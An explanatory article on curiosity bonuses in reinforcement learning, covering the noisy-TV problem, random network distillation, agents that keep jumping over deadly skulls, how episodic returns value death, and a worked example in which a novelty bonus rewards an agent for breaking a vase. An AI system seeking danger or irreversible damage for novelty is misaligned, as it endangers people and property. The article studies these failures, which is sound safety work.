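**Estimating the aleatoric uncertainty** means predicting how large the prediction error will be and subtracting that estimate from the bonus. For the coin, the expected error of 0.25 cancels the actual error of 0.25. *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021), by Augustine Mavor-Parker and colleagues, tested this in a grid of rooms where one action replaced about half of the agent's view with random values. The noise greatly reduced the number of states visited by an agent with a plain prediction-error bonus but barely affected the agent that subtracted the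 expected error.

Two of these papers tested several methods on Mountain Car, a simple task in which a weak car must rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. Both divided the car's possible positions and speeds into 100 bins and measured the share of bins each agent visited. They then added an action that worked like a television remote. In Mazzaglia and colleagues' version, this action redrew an extra, meaningless number while the car either froze or rolled without power. In Hou and colleagues' version, it froze the car and replaced the agent's observation with random numbers.

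| Bonus | 2022 test, no noise | 2022 test, noise (car frozen / rolling) | 2025 test, no noise | 2025 test, noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction error with ICM's features | 92% | 29% / 17% | 91% | 13% |
| RND | 67% | 31% / 28% | 46% | 28% |
| Ensemble disagreement | 91% | 69% / 77% | 91% | 61% |
| Bayesian surprise, network weights (VIME) | 90% | 69% / 84% | – | – |
| Bayesian surprise, hidden variable | 92% | 82% / 87% | – | – |
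| Error minus aleatoric estimate | – | – | 33% | 13% |
| Learning progress | – | – | 77% | 67% |
| Random actions | 15% | 12% / 13% | – | – |

The clearest result was for ICM, which was among the best explorers in both tests without noise but fell to near the level of random actions in two of the three versions with noise. Its features again failed to protect it from randomness that its own actions triggered.

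The ranking of the remedies is less certain, because each team's own method came first in its own noisy test. Learning progress beat the ensemble by six percentage points in the 2025 test, but over five runs its standard deviation was nearly 15 points. It also explored less than the ensemble when there was no noise. The method that subtracts an aleatoric estimate did badly even without noise, unlike in the grid of rooms, so it may need careful tuning or more data. Hou and colleagues report that on a simple image-prediction test this method took about 400 training steps to stop rewarding the random images, compared with about 150 for learning progress.

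Hou and colleagues also ran larger tests. In a 3D maze with 2,176 positions, their agent visited an average of 1,348 across conditions with and without noise, about 95 more than the next-best method. When they changed *Space Invaders* so that standing idle brought up random photographs, the method that scored best on the ordinary game lost its entire score, while the learning-progress method lost 3.9%.

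RND did poorly on both versions of Mountain Car, even though Burda and colleagues designed it to avoid the noisy-TV problem. *Beyond Surprise* (2023) describes a similar result in a maze where the agent carries a television it can watch at any time. The agent received its highest RND bonuses for watching the television. A likely reason is that every burst of static is an image the predictor has never trained on. RND makes the prediction target deterministic, but the predictor can still keep receiving random images as inputs.

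### The alarm and the display

These experiments don't separate failures that may occur because the bonus rewards the wrong thing from those that may occur because the agent doesn't learn how to get a bonus that rewards the right thing. Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett isolate the first cause in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (October 2026) by calculating exactly which behaviour maximises each kind of intrinsic reward in a very small environment.

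The environment is a machine with an alarm that either rings once, after an unknown delay, or never rings. The agent's first action puts the machine permanently into one of two modes. In inspection mode, the machine shows at once whether the alarm will ever ring, and then the display goes blank for good. In play mode, the display stays on but shows nothing about the alarm. The agent sets the digit on the display by pressing one of two buttons, and a fair coin sets the colour. The agent knows from the start how the digit and colour are set. In either mode, the agent will notice the alarm if it rings.

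Inspection is the better form of exploration because an agent that has inspected could perfectly imitate what it would have seen in play mode, by choosing buttons, tossing its own coin for the colours and copying the alarm signals it observed. An agent that has only played cannot imitate inspection in this way. After a million silent steps in play mode, the alarm may ring later or never, and the agent has seen the same things either way. Any attempt to fill in the missing answer will be wrong at least half the time in one of the two cases. If the agent inspects with probability $s$, this unavoidable error is $(1-s)/2$.

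Count-based bonuses favour play over inspection. The version that Viteri and colleagues analyse gives a bonus of $1/\sqrt{N+1}$ for an observation the agent has already seen $N$ times. After inspecting, the agent sees the same blank signal almost every time, so its bonus keeps shrinking. In play mode it sees four combinations of digit and colour. Over a long run, an agent that presses the two buttons equally often collects about 1.85 times as much bonus as one that inspected. For runs of 64 steps or more, every policy that maximises the total bonus skips inspection.

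Surprise also favours play. The first observation carries two bits of surprise in either mode, because the agent considers four outcomes equally likely. After that, the coin adds another bit each time the display changes colour, without end. Every policy that maximises discounted surprise therefore skips inspection, however patient the agent is. This is the noisy-TV problem, and it occurs here even though the agent has nothing left to learn about the television.

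Empowerment, a third type of intrinsic reward, measures how much the agent's actions can influence what it will observe. The random colours do not add to this reward, but it still favours play, because the agent controls the digit on an active display and nothing on a blank one.

Rewards for information about the alarm favour inspection. One measures the information gained in bits, and another, the Brier reward, adds up the squared changes in the agent's probabilities. Both do so over any fixed number of steps and for any discount factor below 1, but not if the agent adds up its rewards over an infinite future without discounting. The agent starts with two bits of uncertainty about the alarm, and in play mode it will also gain two bits on average if it watches forever. Inspection's advantage is that it gets the answer sooner, and timing doesn't affect an undiscounted infinite sum.

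Two other measures of changing beliefs, Hellinger and Absolute, pass the alarm test but fail a test in which the agent can either learn four random bits at once or learn three of them one at a time and never learn the fourth. The Absolute reward adds up the changes in the agent's probabilities for all 16 possibilities. Learning all four bits at once earns 1.875, while learning three separately earns 1 each, so the agent gets 3 for learning less. Hellinger has the same flaw, but information gain and the Brier reward are correctly higher for learning all four bits.

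These results concern perfect optimisers in environments that the researchers designed to separate the objectives. They do not show how often a trained agent would face such a choice, or whether it would find the optimal policy. They do show that better training would not remove a count-based or surprise-based agent's preference for the display. Viteri and colleagues also construct a score that always ranks a better explorer higher, but no general method can compute it.

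### Is distraction a safety problem?

The alarm environment shows one way the noisy-TV problem could be more than an inefficiency. The choice of mode is permanent, so an agent that plays can no longer get the answer. Nothing bad happens when this alarm rings, but if it warned of a fire, an agent that preferred the display would have lost its chance to find out in advance, unless a reset gave it another chance.

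Some sources of unpredictability are also dangerous. The DMLab agent emptied its gun because firing produced unpredictable images, and it got new ammunition in the next episode. A robot with the same bonus would have a reason to do unpredictable things with real equipment where people could get hurt. Measuring prediction error on learned features adds another risk if those features leave out hazards that the agent cannot control.

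The experimental support for these concerns is weak. The tests measured points, rooms and coverage, not harm, in simulators where no one could be hurt. A distracted agent may even be safer than a good explorer. The ICM agent that covered so little of the DMLab maze would also have encountered fewer hazards, had there been any. Only the gun and the sticky actions were standard parts of their environments, whereas researchers added the televisions specifically to attract the agents.

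The remedies can also increase the danger, because an agent that stops watching the television goes back to exploring. In the earlier example of the two doors, an agent that seeks information has as much reason to open the door to the fatal drop as the door to the storeroom. It would lose interest in the drop as soon as it could predict the result, whereas a count-based bonus fades only gradually. In a game with resets, this could spare the agent dozens of deaths, but without resets it would still die the first time.

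## Random network distillation and agents that keep returning to hazards

The agent that paced between two rooms of *Montezuma's Revenge* kept earning a bonus because it had to predict something random. Random network distillation (RND), which Burda and colleagues introduced in 2018, instead gives the agent a prediction problem with a fixed answer. The researchers also observed that agents trained with the RND bonus kept interacting with objects that could kill them.

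### How the bonus works

RND uses two neural networks. The target network receives random weights at the start and never changes. It turns each observation into a list of numbers that have no meaning in themselves. The predictor network receives the same observation, and training adjusts it to reproduce the target's numbers for the observations the agent has collected. The bonus for reaching an observation $x$ is the squared error that remains:

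$$r^i = \big\|\hat f(x) - f(x)\big\|^2$$

Here $f$ is the target and $\hat f$ is the predictor. Suppose that for a new screen the target outputs (0.3, −1.2) and the predictor outputs (0.1, −0.2). The bonus is 0.04 + 1.00 = 1.04. After training on similar screens, the predictor might output (0.28, −1.1), and the bonus would be about 0.01. The predictor's error stays large on screens unlike any in its training data.

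The inputs need rescaling because the target network cannot adapt to them. If they are badly scaled, its outputs hardly vary from one screen to the next and carry little information. Burda and colleagues therefore subtract a running mean from each input, divide by a running standard deviation and clip the result to between −5 and 5. They get the initial statistics by first running a random agent for a short time. They also divide the bonus by a running estimate of the standard deviation of the intrinsic returns, because raw errors differ greatly between games and between stages of training. OpenAI's own account of the work, *Reinforcement learning with prediction-based rewards*, attributes the difference between an agent that never leaves the first room and one that can pass the first level to small implementation details.

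The agent's value network has two outputs, or heads, one estimating the future game reward ($V_E$) and the other the future bonuses ($V_I$). The agent learns from their sum, $V = V_E + V_I$. With two heads, the designer can discount the two kinds of reward differently. Burda and colleagues used discount factors of 0.999 for the game reward and 0.99 for the bonus, so a game reward 500 steps away keeps 61% of its weight, while a bonus at the same distance keeps less than 1%. The designer can also let the sum of future bonuses continue past "game over" while the sum of game rewards stops there, which changes what the agent loses by dying. When both sums stopped at "game over", two heads did no better than one.

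### Which prediction errors remain

Burda and colleagues list four reasons why a prediction can be wrong. First, the predictor may have trained on too few similar examples. This is epistemic uncertainty, and it is the only one of the four that a novelty bonus should reward. Second, the answer may be random. Third, the predictor may lack information it needs or be too simple to represent the answer. Fourth, training may fail to find a good predictor even though one exists.

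RND avoids prediction error from a random target, because the target network always gives the same output for the same screen. It also avoids error from an inadequate predictor, because the predictor can have the same architecture as the target and could in principle match it exactly. Failures of training still cause error, which raises the bonus just as real novelty does.

The experiments with televisions showed that OpenAI overstated its conclusion that these choices make RND "immune to the noisy-TV problem". In *Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization*, Mhammedi and Cohan (2026) use RND but warn that it can keep assigning high novelty to random observations.

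Burda and colleagues used images of handwritten digits to check that the error tracks familiarity. They trained a predictor on a mixture of zeros, which stood for familiar states, and one other digit, which stood for a rarely visited state. They varied the proportions but kept the total number of images the same. The error on new images of the rarer digit fell as the number of training examples of that digit rose. Ordinary gradient descent also did not copy the target network perfectly, which answers the objection that a good enough training algorithm might leave no error even on images it had never seen.

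An agent's training data are less orderly because they change as the agent moves. In *Does Novelty-Based Exploration Maximize Novelty?*, Mahankali, Hong and Agrawal trained an RND agent in a small grid world with no task reward and mapped the bonus during training. In one corner, the bonus rose from zero after 10 episodes to nearly 0.2 after 20, which was then the highest value in the grid. Similar rises occurred with larger predictors. The bonus is therefore not a reliable visit count, even in a world simple enough to record visits in a table.

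Zanger, Wu and colleagues (2026) proved in *On the Equivalence of Random Network Distillation, Deep Ensembles, and Bayesian Inference* that, for infinitely wide networks trained to convergence, the squared RND error used as the bonus matches the variance of an ensemble of networks, up to a constant factor. In this limit, an RND model with 512 outputs is equivalent to an ensemble of 513 separate networks. Real networks are finite and the agent's data keep changing, so the match is only approximate. But even with an exact match, the bonus would measure only how uncertain the networks are about an observation, which doesn't depend on whether the agent survives there.

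### The scores, and what has surpassed them

On *Montezuma's Revenge*, the RND agent averaged 8,152 points, more than both the agent without a bonus and the average human, who scored 4,753. The best version often found 22 of the 24 rooms in the first level. Agents trained only on the bonus, without the game's reward, consistently found more than half of the rooms. Running 1,024 copies of the game in parallel raised the average to 10,070, and one long run with 32 copies visited all 24 rooms, passed the level and reached 17,500 points.

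The bonus also made a large difference on *Private Eye* and *Venture*, but it did little on the other three games. The RND agent scored 3,906 on *Gravitar*, compared with 3,426 for the agent without a bonus, and was slightly behind on *Solaris*. On *Pitfall!*, neither agent found any positive reward. Burda and colleagues concluded that RND handles local exploration, such as whether to touch a particular object, but not long-term plans. The first level of *Montezuma's Revenge* has six doors and four keys that each work once. Two locked doors protect the final room, so the agent has to save two keys and give up the immediate reward for opening easier doors, which it rarely did.

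Search methods were the first to break the record. *Go-Explore* (2019) introduced an algorithm that keeps an archive of places it has reached and returns to them before exploring further. With hand-coded knowledge of the game, it averaged 666,474 points, and its best score was 18 million, compared with the human record of 1.2 million. Mhammedi and Cohan use no such knowledge. Their program runs many copies of the game with mostly random actions, repeatedly duplicates the most promising copy, and then trains a policy on the best routes it finds. They compare it with a version of Go-Explore that also lacks hand-coded knowledge, and with MEME and BYOL-Hindsight, two newer agents that use intrinsic rewards.

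| Method | *Montezuma's Revenge* | *Pitfall!* | *Venture* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average human | 4,753 | 6,464 | 1,188 |
| RND | 8,152 | −3 | 1,859 |
| MEME | 9,429 | 7,821 | 2,583 |
| BYOL-Hindsight (approximate) | 14,517 | 16,211 | 2,328 |
| Go-Explore, no hand-coded knowledge | 43,791 | 6,945 | 2,281 |
| Mhammedi and Cohan | 196,312 | 101,972 | 6,436 |

The methods did not have equal resources. Mhammedi and Cohan's final training stage alone took 15 to 20 billion frames, compared with just under two billion for RND, and the search methods could restore saved positions. But the strongest method in the table, Mhammedi and Cohan's, still uses RND error to choose between copies with equal scores. When they replaced it with a random choice, the search did not complete the first level.

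*Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (Lintunen and Machado, 2026) describes an agent that uses no novelty bonus. Instead, it learns skills that carry it between distant parts of a game. Among agents that learn from a single copy of the game, it set a record on ten of the hardest Atari games, although it did not get a positive score on *Pitfall!*. Two of the skills it learned in the first room of *Montezuma's Revenge* also let it avoid deadly skulls in rooms it had never seen. These are selected examples, but they contrast sharply with the RND agent's behavior around skulls.

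### Skulls, laser gates and vanishing bridges

The first figure in the RND paper plots the bonus over a single episode of *Montezuma's Revenge*, the first in which the agent picked up a torch. By then it had passed through 17 rooms, opened two doors and collected gems, keys, a sword and an amulet. Burda and colleagues numbered 21 moments along the curve and matched many of the spikes to events in the game. Twelve of the 21 moments were deaths or near misses, with four lost lives and eight narrow escapes from an enemy. The largest spike came from the torch, which was new to the agent, and the smaller ones came from fairly rare events that it had already experienced several times.

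The bonus therefore rewarded this agent repeatedly for dying and nearly dying. The figure does not establish that the agent tried to cause these events, since it shows a single episode, which the researchers chose because the agent picks up the torch in it.

A short passage titled "Dancing with Skulls" has the better evidence for that. Burda and colleagues noticed that once an agent had obtained all the game rewards it could reliably get, it often kept interacting with dangerous objects. In *Montezuma's Revenge* it jumped back and forth over a moving skull, moved in between laser gates, and stepped on and off disappearing bridges. They saw similar behaviour in *Pitfall!*. They say this "might be related" to dangerous states being difficult to reach, and therefore rare in the agent's experience.

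### Does rarity explain it?

A small example shows how danger could keep a bonus high. Suppose an agent finds two new places, each 18 steps from its starting point. One is a safe alcove, where every step gives the agent another look. The other is a ledge where it can jump over a skull. Each jump takes one step and kills the agent half the time, after which the agent restarts and has to walk back. It averages two jumps per life, so it gets two looks at the hazard every 20 steps.

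After spending 1,000 steps on each place, the agent has seen the alcove 982 times and the ledge about 100 times. If the bonus shrinks like $1/\sqrt{n}$, as in count-based methods, it is now 0.032 in the alcove and 0.1 on the ledge. The ledge's bonus would fall to the alcove's level only after 982 jumps in total, about 491 of which would kill the agent.

The deaths that preserve the bonus on the ledge also make it slow to collect. The agent receives 0.1 twice in every 20 steps there, or 0.01 per step, compared with 0.032 per step in the alcove. An agent maximizing its bonus would stay in the alcove until the bonus there had also fallen to 0.01, which takes 10,000 looks. Rarity can explain why a clumsy agent keeps returning to a hazard, but it doesn't explain well why the agent would settle there.

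This explanation works better for an agent that has become skilful. Jumping back and forth over a skull suggests that the agent survives most of its jumps. If the agent in the example stopped dying after its first 100 jumps, it would move to the ledge at once, because the bonus there would be 0.1 per step, three times the bonus in the alcove. In that case, danger would have kept the data scarce while the agent was learning, leaving a bonus that the skilled agent could easily collect. But the bonus should soon fade, since another 882 safe jumps would reduce it to the alcove's level. Burda and colleagues do not report how long the dancing lasted, so it is unknown whether it faded in this way.

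Several other causes are possible, and some would make the behaviour last longer:

- Hazards in these games move or change, so they produce a greater variety of images. If a skull and the agent can each be in 20 positions, the predictor has 400 combinations to learn, compared with 20 for an empty room. The prediction-error agents in DMLab that stood close to textured walls may have had a similar reason. On this account, a harmless moving object would attract the agent just as much.
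- The bonus can recover, as Mahankali and colleagues found in their grid world. A hazard that the agent had thoroughly explored could become attractive again later.
- The agent may not be maximising the bonus very well. After 20 episodes in the grid world, random actions earned 21.5 in bonuses per episode and the trained agent earned 0.62. Mahankali and colleagues also replaced the bonus with randomly generated rewards unrelated to novelty, and these matched RND on most of the 13 Atari games they tested, though not on *Montezuma's Revenge*. Some of what an RND agent does may therefore have little to do with which states are rare.

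The penalty for dying is also small in these games. In the RND experiments, an episode continued after the agent lost a life, and *Montezuma's Revenge* does not deduct points for a lost life. *First return, then explore* (2020), a later paper on Go-Explore, reports that one version of the agent learned to sacrifice lives to get past hazards or to return more quickly to a room's entrance. The skull in the first room disappears after one collision, so a single spare life makes the room much easier to leave, as *Reinforcement Learning via Reasoning from Demonstration* (2020) notes. According to *TopoExplore* (2026), death in *Pitfall!* moves the player to the left edge of the screen and can serve as a teleport.

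These incentives could lead an agent with no curiosity to run into a skull. But they do not explain why an agent would repeatedly jump over the same skull, which earns no points and provides no shortcut. Some effect of the bonus is still the most plausible cause of that behaviour, and this is supported by the fact that the agent started jumping only when it had run out of game rewards.

### How far the observation reaches

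The evidence is qualitative. Burda and colleagues described what they saw their agents do in two games. They did not count deaths, measure time spent near hazards, or compare the agents' behavior around hazards with that of agents without a bonus. Wołczyk, Cupiał and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-tuning Reinforcement Learning Models is Secretly a Forgetting Mitigation Problem*, later trained agents with RND on *Montezuma's Revenge* to study how they forget earlier training, but they measured returns and progress through rooms, not contact with hazards.

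In *Pitfall!*, the player loses points for touching a rolling barrel. The RND agent's published average score was −3, so by the end of training it can seldom have lost points this way. It may have been drawn to hazards without often being hurt by them, at least by the ones that affect the score. A direct test would add a harmless copy of the skull to *Montezuma's Revenge* and record deaths and time spent near each skull, with and without the bonus. More time near the deadly skull would suggest that the agent is drawn to situations that are rare because they are dangerous, while equal time near both would suggest that it is drawn to movement.

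The RND agent could hardly have developed its habit of repeatedly jumping over skulls without resets, because it learned to make the jump by dying in a game that always gave it another life. An agent with one life, at the ledge in the example, makes two jumps on average, including the one that kills it, and its chance of surviving ten is 1 in 1,024. After two visits the bonus is still 0.71, so the typical agent dies while the hazard is still almost new to it. A more realistic worry is a machine that learns in a simulator both to get past a hazard and to keep returning to it, and then meets a real hazard that behaves slightly differently.

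Mhammedi and Cohan's search shows that a program can use RND error without being rewarded for danger. Their program marks a copy of the game as dead when the player loses a life or, in *Pitfall!*, loses any points. It overwrites dead copies with the surviving copy that has the most points, and uses RND error only to break ties among survivors. If every copy dies, the program goes back several saved positions, which can take it back to before death became certain. High RND error at the moment of death therefore doesn't affect where the search goes next.

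This protection requires a person to decide in advance what counts as death, and a way to restore a saved position. Mhammedi and Cohan acknowledge that such resets are often impractical on physical systems. Many copies also still die during the search, which is harmless only because they are copies.

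## When a curious agent avoids death and when it does not

In several games, agents rewarded only by a curiosity bonus learned to stay alive, although dying carried no penalty. The RND agents that jumped back and forth over skulls in another game seemed reckless by comparison. Whether a curious agent avoids death depends largely on where it finds itself after dying, and on how its return accounts for that.

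### Curious agents that learned to survive

Pathak and colleagues trained their ICM agent on the first level of *Super Mario Bros.* without any reward from the game. It learned to cross more than 30% of the level and to dodge and kill enemies. They suggest this may be because an agent that keeps getting killed sees only a small part of the level. That part soon becomes predictable and stops producing a bonus, so the agent has to survive to find anything new.

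The agent did not survive reliably. On the first level, it covered an average distance of 711 in the paper's units, but half of its attempts got no further than 200 and only 36% passed 600. Its skill also depended on how the level looked. Without further training, the same agent averaged 32 on the second level, which is set at night, and 319 on the third, which has different enemies but the same daylight as the first.

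More training on the third level, again with only the curiosity bonus, reduced that distance from 319 to 97. The agent could hardly get past one difficult point and could already predict almost everything before it, so its bonus fell nearly to zero and its policy slowly degenerated. Pathak and colleagues compare this to boredom. The distances don't show whether the agent died sooner or stopped moving forward, but in either case it lost useful behavior as the bonus that had produced it faded.

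In their large-scale study of curiosity, Burda and colleagues trained a Mario agent on 2,048 copies of the game at once. It discovered 11 levels, found secret rooms and defeated bosses. They also compared curious agents with a random agent on 48 Atari games. The curious agent scored higher in 75% of the games with ICM's features and in 70% with random features. In a few games, such as *Atlantis* and *Ice Hockey*, a curious agent could do worse than a random one.

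A game score measures survival only indirectly, but in *Breakout* the two are closely linked. The player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks, which disappear when the ball hits them. The longer the agent keeps the ball in play, the more irregular and harder to predict the pattern of remaining bricks becomes. When the agent runs out of lives, the game restores the full wall, which the agent has seen many times. In a two-player version of *Pong* with curious agents on both sides, the rallies eventually became so long that they broke the emulator.

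Burda and colleagues removed the signal that tells an agent an episode has ended, because that signal can reveal the task. In *Breakout*, an agent that earns one point for every step it stays alive will get a high score without any curiosity. If it lost a point for every step instead, it would try to die as soon as possible. Without the signal, death is just another transition, from the last screen of one game to the first screen of the next, and the agent should avoid it "only if it is boring". The agents did avoid it, which Burda and colleagues attribute to death returning them to the familiar opening of each game.

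They add that earlier experiments without task rewards neglected this point. The 2017 Mario agent may therefore have been cautious partly because its return stopped at death, which makes the 2018 results better evidence that a familiar start is enough to make an agent avoid death. A more direct test would change the opening of the game after every death. If the explanation is right, agents should then die more often, because each restart would show them something new.

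### How the return values a death

With an episodic intrinsic return, the sum of future bonuses stops when the episode ends. With a non-episodic one, it continues into the next life. Suppose an action earns a bonus $r^i$ and ends the game. Its value is then

$$\text{episodic: } r^i \qquad\qquad \text{non-episodic: } r^i + \gamma V_I(s_0)$$

where $s_0$ is the starting state and $V_I(s_0)$ is the total of discounted bonuses that the agent expects to collect from there.

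In the RND paper, Burda and colleagues argue for the non-episodic version with the example of Alice, who is playing a video game and suspects that there is a secret room. Reaching it takes a tricky manoeuvre that will probably end her game, but she is very curious about what is inside. If she fails, she loses only the time it takes to replay the opening, which no longer interests her much. An episodic agent would value everything after "game over" at zero, which they argue could make it too cautious.

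The two returns can lead to opposite choices. Suppose a jump succeeds half the time and earns bonuses worth 10 when it does, while a safe path earns bonuses worth 6. If the jump fails, the agent dies and restarts, and the restart earns bonuses worth 4.

| | Value of the jump | Value of the safe path | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Episodic return | ½ × 10 + ½ × 0 = 5 | 6 | Safe path |
| Non-episodic return | ½ × 10 + ½ × 4 = 7 | 6 | Jump |

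The episodic agent would jump only if its chance of success were above 60%. The non-episodic agent would jump if its chance were just over one in three, so it accepts a nearly two-thirds risk of death.

In a game, the non-episodic agent is right to count the 4 it expects after a restart, because it does get another life. Where there is no restart, the jump is worth only 5, so an agent that values it at 7 overvalues a jump that kills it half the time.

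The episodic return gives the correct total for an agent with one life, but this does not make the agent safe. If the bonuses beyond the jump were worth 100 instead of 10, an episodic agent would accept a 93% chance of death to reach them, because it treats death only as the loss of future bonuses. The example also assumes that the agent knows its chance of success, which it would normally learn by failing.

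### When dying becomes cheap

The value of a restart falls as the agent gets to know the start of the game. Once it drops below 2 in the example, the non-episodic agent also chooses the safe path. This is how a curious agent can learn to avoid death in *Super Mario Bros.* without receiving a penalty.

How much an agent loses by dying also depends on how long it takes to get back to something new. Suppose the nearest unfamiliar place is 300 steps from the start and nothing along the way earns a bonus. With a discount factor of 0.99, that place keeps only 5% of its value at the start, so an agent that dies just before reaching it loses nearly all of that value. With a discount factor of 0.999, the place keeps 74%. An agent with a higher discount factor therefore loses less by dying.

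This may help explain why RND agents played with skulls while Mario agents learned to avoid enemies. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, a player with lives to spare returns to the room's entrance after dying, so a death near a skull may set the agent back only a few steps. A curious agent loses much more when Mario dies if he has to repeat a large part of a familiar level. No experiment has compared the two games in this way. Their enemies also behave differently, and the agents computed their bonuses differently.

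A non-episodic agent sometimes has a reason to die on purpose. Burda and colleagues noticed that if an agent counted game rewards from after "game over" toward its return, it could collect a reward near the start, end the game and repeat the cycle forever. They therefore let only the bonuses count past that point. But an agent that has fully explored a room it can't leave may also expect more bonuses from restarting than from staying. The incentive would be stronger in a game that generates a new level each time, since the start would never become familiar.

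### Rooms found with each kind of return

Burda and colleagues compared episodic and non-episodic returns on *Montezuma's Revenge*, using agents that received the RND bonus but no game reward. The non-episodic agents found more rooms and reached higher scores. They found more rooms with a discount factor of 0.999 than with 0.99, and one agent trained with 0.999 found 21 of the 24 rooms in the first level. In four of the five runs with 0.999, the best score was 6,700.

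The advantage shrank when the agents also received the game reward. Agents with non-episodic bonuses still found more rooms, but their average scores were similar to those of agents with episodic bonuses. Burda and colleagues think the game reward helped both kinds of agent keep useful behaviour. Cutting off the bonuses at "game over" therefore reduced exploration somewhat but had little effect on scores, which could be an acceptable trade-off for an agent that will later have only one life.

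The experiment does not show that the episodic agents were more careful. Burda and colleagues measured rooms and scores, not deaths, and an agent can find fewer rooms for many reasons. Also, for both kinds of agent, an episode ended only when the last life was lost, so not every death ended the episode.

### Counting deaths among lava and ice

Mantiuk, Zhou and Wu (2025) did count deaths in *From Curiosity to Competence*. Their agent starts in the corner of a grid containing walls, ice and lava. Lava kills the agent and ends the episode, while ice makes its movements unpredictable. To leave the first area, the agent has to pass through a gap between walls and lava. It can then reach a larger area by a short route across the ice or a longer route over ordinary floor. At each step it can move forward, turn left or turn right.

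They compared three intrinsic rewards. Novelty is higher in states that the agent has visited less often. Information gain measures how much the agent expects its next observation to change its model of the environment. Empowerment measures how much control the agent has over its next state:

$$\mathfrak{E}(s) = \max_{\omega(a|s)} I(S';A\mid s)$$

$I$ is the mutual information between the action $A$ and the next state $S'$, or how much knowing one reveals about the other. The maximum is over all possible ways $\omega$ of choosing actions. On ordinary floor, the three actions lead to three different, predictable states, so empowerment is $\log_2 3$, about 1.58 bits. If the agent slid at random with the same probabilities whatever action it took, empowerment would be zero.

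The first experiments used a tabular agent, which received its exact position and direction and kept a table of what had followed each action. Mantiuk and colleagues ran it five times with each reward, for 10,000 steps per run. The agent rewarded for information gain explored most thoroughly, but it kept returning to the ice to learn exactly how it would slide, and it often slipped into the lava and died.

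The results are plotted as curves, without printed totals. The axes for states discovered and for deaths are both marked at 300, which suggests that the highest curves reached the hundreds. Three hundred deaths in 10,000 steps would be about one every 33 steps.

Information gain should eventually fade on ice, as it does for a coin whose odds the agent has learned. In this experiment, the way the agent learns probably slowed this down. After seeing the result of an action once, the agent is about 99% sure that the same thing will happen again. This is correct on ordinary floor, but on ice the agent soon sees a different result and has to revise its model, and it may need many more slides to learn the odds. The agent restarted after each trip that ended in lava, so it could return and continue learning.

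The agent that sought empowerment stayed in its starting state and never died, partly because the formula gives an estimated empowerment of zero for any state where the agent has not yet tried an action. In such a state, its model treats every outcome as equally likely whatever the agent does. This estimate is pessimistic because it treats the agent as having no control anywhere unfamiliar. The agent therefore avoids lava without having learned that lava is fatal, but it also avoids the rest of the grid.

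Adding the two rewards worked better than using either alone. A partly learned floor tile offers both information and control, whereas ice offers information but little control. The combined agent explored most of the grid and discovered more states per death. But Mantiuk and colleagues note that it avoided uncontrollable places only after it had recognised them. It had to experience the ice first, and a single slide can be fatal beside lava.

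### An agent that learns from pixels

The second set of experiments used Dreamer, an agent that learns a compressed model of the world from images, and ran for a million steps. With empowerment alone, Dreamer explored all of its starting room but never got through the gap. Combining empowerment with information gain helped again, but less than it had for the tabular agent.

Mantiuk and colleagues then trained Dreamer in four simpler kinds of grid, each either harmful or harmless and either predictable or random. The novelty agent saw the least variety, because small changes in its learned model kept making familiar places look new. The information-gain agent became fixated on walls that moved at random. In predictable grids, the empowerment agent settled in open areas away from walls and lava. In random grids it kept moving, because standing still no longer preserved its control.

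After this training, they tested the agents in new layouts with only the task reward. Every agent scored between 0.70 and 0.88 in three of the four kinds of grid, but all five scored between −0.22 and −0.39 in the fourth. The fourth was presumably one of the harmful kinds, since only those had penalties. If so, none of the intrinsic rewards prepared the agents well for that hazard, even when combined with empowerment.

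Empowerment is also a limited counterweight to curiosity because it measures only the agent's own control. Lava reduces that control by killing the agent, but an accident that hurts somebody else may not reduce it. Empowerment can even discourage an agent from learning about danger. In the alarm environment of *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, it favours playing with the display over inspecting the alarm.

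### Survival without a restart

Leike (2016) points out in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* that losing an Atari game isn't a real failure for an agent, because it just goes back to the start. The agent therefore has no strong incentive to be careful. The Mario agents learned to avoid death without a penalty because dying made them repeat familiar ground. Williams and Yampolskiy (2021) write in *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* that such an agent avoids death only because restarting is "boring" to it, and that this can't ensure safety.

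A robot that drives off a cliff does not go back to a familiar starting point, as a game agent does after dying. Training it in a simulator with an episodic return would at least exclude bonuses after death from what it learns to maximize, but it would still have to learn where the danger lies. Leike notes that reflexes and social training protect people from mistakes they have never made, whereas the reinforcement learning algorithms of the time learned about bad states only by visiting them. A simulator makes those visits harmless, but this helps only if what the agent learns there carries over to the real cliff, and the Mario agent's skill barely carried over when the game changed from day to night.

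## Bonuses as an incentive to change the world irreversibly

A curious agent that stays alive will eventually use up the novelty around it. *Go-Explore* describes intrinsic reward as "nearly always a consumable resource", because an agent becomes less curious about a state the more often it visits it. *Curious Replay for Model-based Adaptation* (2023) shows this in an experiment where an object appeared partway through training. One agent soon interacted with the object many times, but its interaction count then levelled off. By 900,000 steps, its total was similar to those of two agents that had started more slowly.

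When its surroundings are no longer novel, the agent can go somewhere else or change them, sometimes irreversibly, until they look new.

### A room with a vase

Suppose a closed room contains a vase and ten positions where the agent can stand, and the agent has visited each position 100 times. With a bonus of $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of visits to a state, every step now earns about 0.1. If the agent knocks the vase over, the same ten positions become ten new states, because each now includes a broken vase, and each earns a bonus of 1 on the first visit. Over the next 1,000 steps, the agent collects about 186 in bonuses, compared with 83 if it had left the vase alone. Breaking each additional vase would bring a similar gain.

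The bonus is the same whether or not anyone can mend the vase. Pushing a chair into a new position would also create ten new states, and the agent could push it back. An agent with plenty of chairs to move therefore has less incentive to break anything. But a room usually has many more disordered arrangements than tidy ones, so an agent looking for new arrangements will mostly find disordered ones.

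### Why a patient agent waits

A good counter-argument is that breaking the vase destroys any novelty the intact room still holds. The agent can study the intact vase first and the fragments later, but not the reverse. Suppose the room is new and the agent has 2,000 steps to spend there. If it breaks the vase immediately, it collects about 269 in bonuses. If it waits until halfway, it collects 186 in each half, or 372 in total.

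A far-sighted agent therefore leaves alone anything it can still get new observations from, and has an incentive to destroy things once it can't. A growing plant might be safe for much longer than a vase, because it keeps changing on its own. The claim that a curious superintelligence would preserve humanity rests on similar reasoning.

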